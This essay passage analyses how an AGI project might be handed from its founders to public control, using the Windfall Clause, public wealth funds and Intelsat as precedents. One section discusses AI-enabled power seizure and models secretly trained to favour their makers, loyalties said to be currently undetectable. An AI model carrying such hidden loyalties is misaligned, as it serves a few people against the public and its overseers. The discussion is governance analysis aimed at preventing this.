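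Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI, but its formula could also cap what former holders keep. An AI company would promise in advance to give away a share of its profits if they ever exceeded some large fraction of the world's output, such as 1 percent, and the share would rise with the profits. The main reason to expect companies to agree is that such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs almost nothing when they make it. It would bind a company only if courts could enforce it against an organisation that had become extremely powerful.

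Public wealth funds have attracted more attention from politicians. In April 2026 OpenAI called for a fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Thubron 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the American government 5 percent of OpenAI and wanted other leading laboratories to do the same, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

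SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* values the 5 percent stake at nearly 43 billion dollars and says the fund would probably need an act of Congress. The talks were at an early stage. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that a source told Reuters the White House had not discussed a stake with Anthropic. Anthropic had instead suggested paying Americans a "digital dividend" from taxes on AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a public fund to own nearly half of each company.

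These funds pay the public but leave the holders in control, so they are not successor vehicles. They could delay a handover. Citizens who get a yearly payment from the laboratories have a reason not to interfere with them, and a government that profits from a company may regulate it less strictly. Thubron mentions critics who make this last point. A fund could become a successor vehicle if a government used it to pay the holders after they left.

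The American government's arrangement with U.S. Steel is closer to what a handover needs. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government took a "golden share", which gave it a veto over decisions such as plant closures but no equity, so the owners kept their income. A golden share in an AI laboratory could cover the training, release and use of its systems. Its holder could block decisions but not make them, so it would be only part of a handover.

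A government could also take ownership of the systems and license a company to run them for a fixed term, much as Chile leases its lithium salt flat to SQM. The former holders would have a good chance of winning the first licence because they know the systems best, but they could lose a later one to a competitor. Of the commercial options, this one would appeal most to founders, since it pays them and lets them continue the work.

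### Intelsat

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, passed from governments to private owners. It began in 1964 with eleven countries. Comsat, an American company, held about 61 percent at first and managed the system. Later, each member's share of the costs and votes depended on how much it used the satellites, so the American share fell as other countries' use grew.

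In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a better precedent for an international AGI project than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. They expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce, rather than for war or science. They also think Intelsat's history shows that several countries can build a strategically important technology together.

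In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill says he thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. In his proposal, a small group of democracies would found the project and vote in proportion to their equity, with the United States holding 52 percent. No one could train the most advanced systems outside the project, and its members would share control of the computers and models. He says he is not confident in all of this. An alternative is to keep the companies and sell shares in them widely across countries, which would need less agreement between governments but would leave the companies' managers in charge.

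Intelsat's members privatised their treaty organisation in 2001, moving its satellites to a new company in which their telephone operators received shares. Other satellite companies had complained that its immunities as an international body gave it an unfair advantage, and an American law of 2000 threatened to restrict its access to the American market unless it privatised. A small intergovernmental body remained to ensure that poor and remote countries kept their connections.

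The shares worked as a successor vehicle for the operators, who exchanged a privileged position for something they could sell. Private equity firms bought the company in 2005 and loaded it with debt. It filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and its competitor SES bought it in 2025.

Intelsat's members had little left to lose by 2001, because competitors' satellites and undersea cables already carried much of the traffic and nobody could use a share in the network to seize a government. An AGI project that still had a monopoly would be far harder to give up. Intelsat also shows the risk of handing a public system to private owners, since what remained of its public purpose then depended on a small body with few powers.

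### How a vehicle could help people seize power

The case against using a party or company to ease a handover is stronger for an AGI project than for most dictatorships. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a very small group, perhaps one person, take over a country. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove that check. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about AI systems loyal to a few leaders, loyalties that developers hide in the systems, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable models.

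A successor party or company could preserve each of these dangers. A licensed operator has daily access to the systems and could use more capable versions than anyone else sees. A director with a reserved seat might block an inspection. Myanmar's army reversed its exit within hours because it had kept its weapons and its chain of command. In an AGI project, the equivalent of those weapons is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the system, so a former holder who kept a copy would not need a party to keep influence.

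Hidden loyalties are worse in one respect, because the new holders might not know about them. A developer could train a model to favour its makers under certain conditions, then hand it over in apparent good faith. Researchers don't yet have reliable ways to find such a loyalty in a large model, so even if a party or company persuaded the current holders to agree to a handover, the public could gain very little control.

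Money would also matter more than in Chile or Myanmar. Suppose a company made profits equal to a tenth of the world's output, and its founders kept 5 percent of them after stepping down. They would receive half a percent of the world's output each year, which is more than 500 billion dollars today. The improper payments that SQM admitted came to only about 15 million dollars. Founders with that income could pay for campaigns, newspapers and lobbyists in every large country.

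Rewarding the people who control an AGI project for handing it over may also be unfair, since nobody elected them, and it might encourage others to seek control in order to sell it. Amnesties for dictators raise the same problem, and most people accept some of them because the alternative may be a war. The case for a reward is weaker when a government can pass a law to regulate or nationalise a laboratory at little risk, as it probably still can today. It then doesn't need to pay the founders much more than a fair price for their shares.

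These objections apply less to some vehicles than to others. A capped payment to people without access to the systems carries little risk of a coup, but a licence to run the systems carries a lot.

### Conditions for a vehicle

AGI projects and governments should agree on a party or company to ease the handover before anyone knows who will build AGI first. Suppose five projects are equally likely to win, winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and the race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Each project then expects 0.7 × 100 / 5 = 14 from racing. If an agreement ended the race and shared 80 equally, each would get 16, so all five should sign. Once a project has won, it would get 100 by refusing and only 16 by signing, so it has no reason to agree.

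The winner would have just as much reason to break an agreement it had signed earlier. The deal therefore needs enforcement that doesn't depend on the winner's goodwill, such as other countries' control of some of the chips and data centres. Legal terms alone would be a weak guarantee if the project's leaders felt safe from overthrow.

A cap has to be high enough to persuade the holders and low enough to leave them without much political power. In the example with a 2 percent chance of overthrow, holders who were certain of a licence worth 80 would still need a little over 14 more to hand over. With a 20 percent chance, they would need nothing more. The cap can be lower if the agreement is made early, when holders are less secure. It should be a fixed sum, because nobody knows how much a percentage of an AGI company would be worth. The holders should be paid only after the handover, in instalments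 that stop if they break the terms.

The vehicle must be able to lose, so a party should get no help from the electoral rules, a licence should come up for competition, and a reserved seat should expire. The holders then can't be sure of keeping influence, which makes the vehicle less attractive, but a payment that doesn't depend on winning compensates for that. In the inequality, a stake worth 20 cut the necessary chance of winning from 56 to 33 percent without giving the holders any seats or votes. Miller and others found that successor parties do harm mostly by keeping advantages they had as rulers, and a fixed payment is the easiest advantage to limit.

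The party or company should have no control of the AI systems. The former holders would have to give up the weights, the passwords and the right to train new versions. Outside experts would have to examine the training records for signs of hidden loyalties in the systems while the former holders still had an incentive to cooperate, which is another reason to delay part of the payment.

Using a licensed operator conflicts with this condition, because the operator needs access to the systems to run them. A public body could reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own computers, requiring its approval for any further training and using a second company to check the operator's work. Some risk would remain, because the operator's engineers would understand the systems better than their supervisors. If a government can't supervise an operator that closely, it would do better to pay the former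 holders and hire their engineers itself.

The conditions also favour different vehicles for different holders. Investors need only money, and a capped stake should satisfy them. Officials need limits on what their successors may do with the systems, and a party that can win again. Founders who mainly fear misuse would gain most from the same limits and a council with a right to inspect and publish. None of the four conditions removes that fear entirely, since the founders would have to trust an institution they no longer run.
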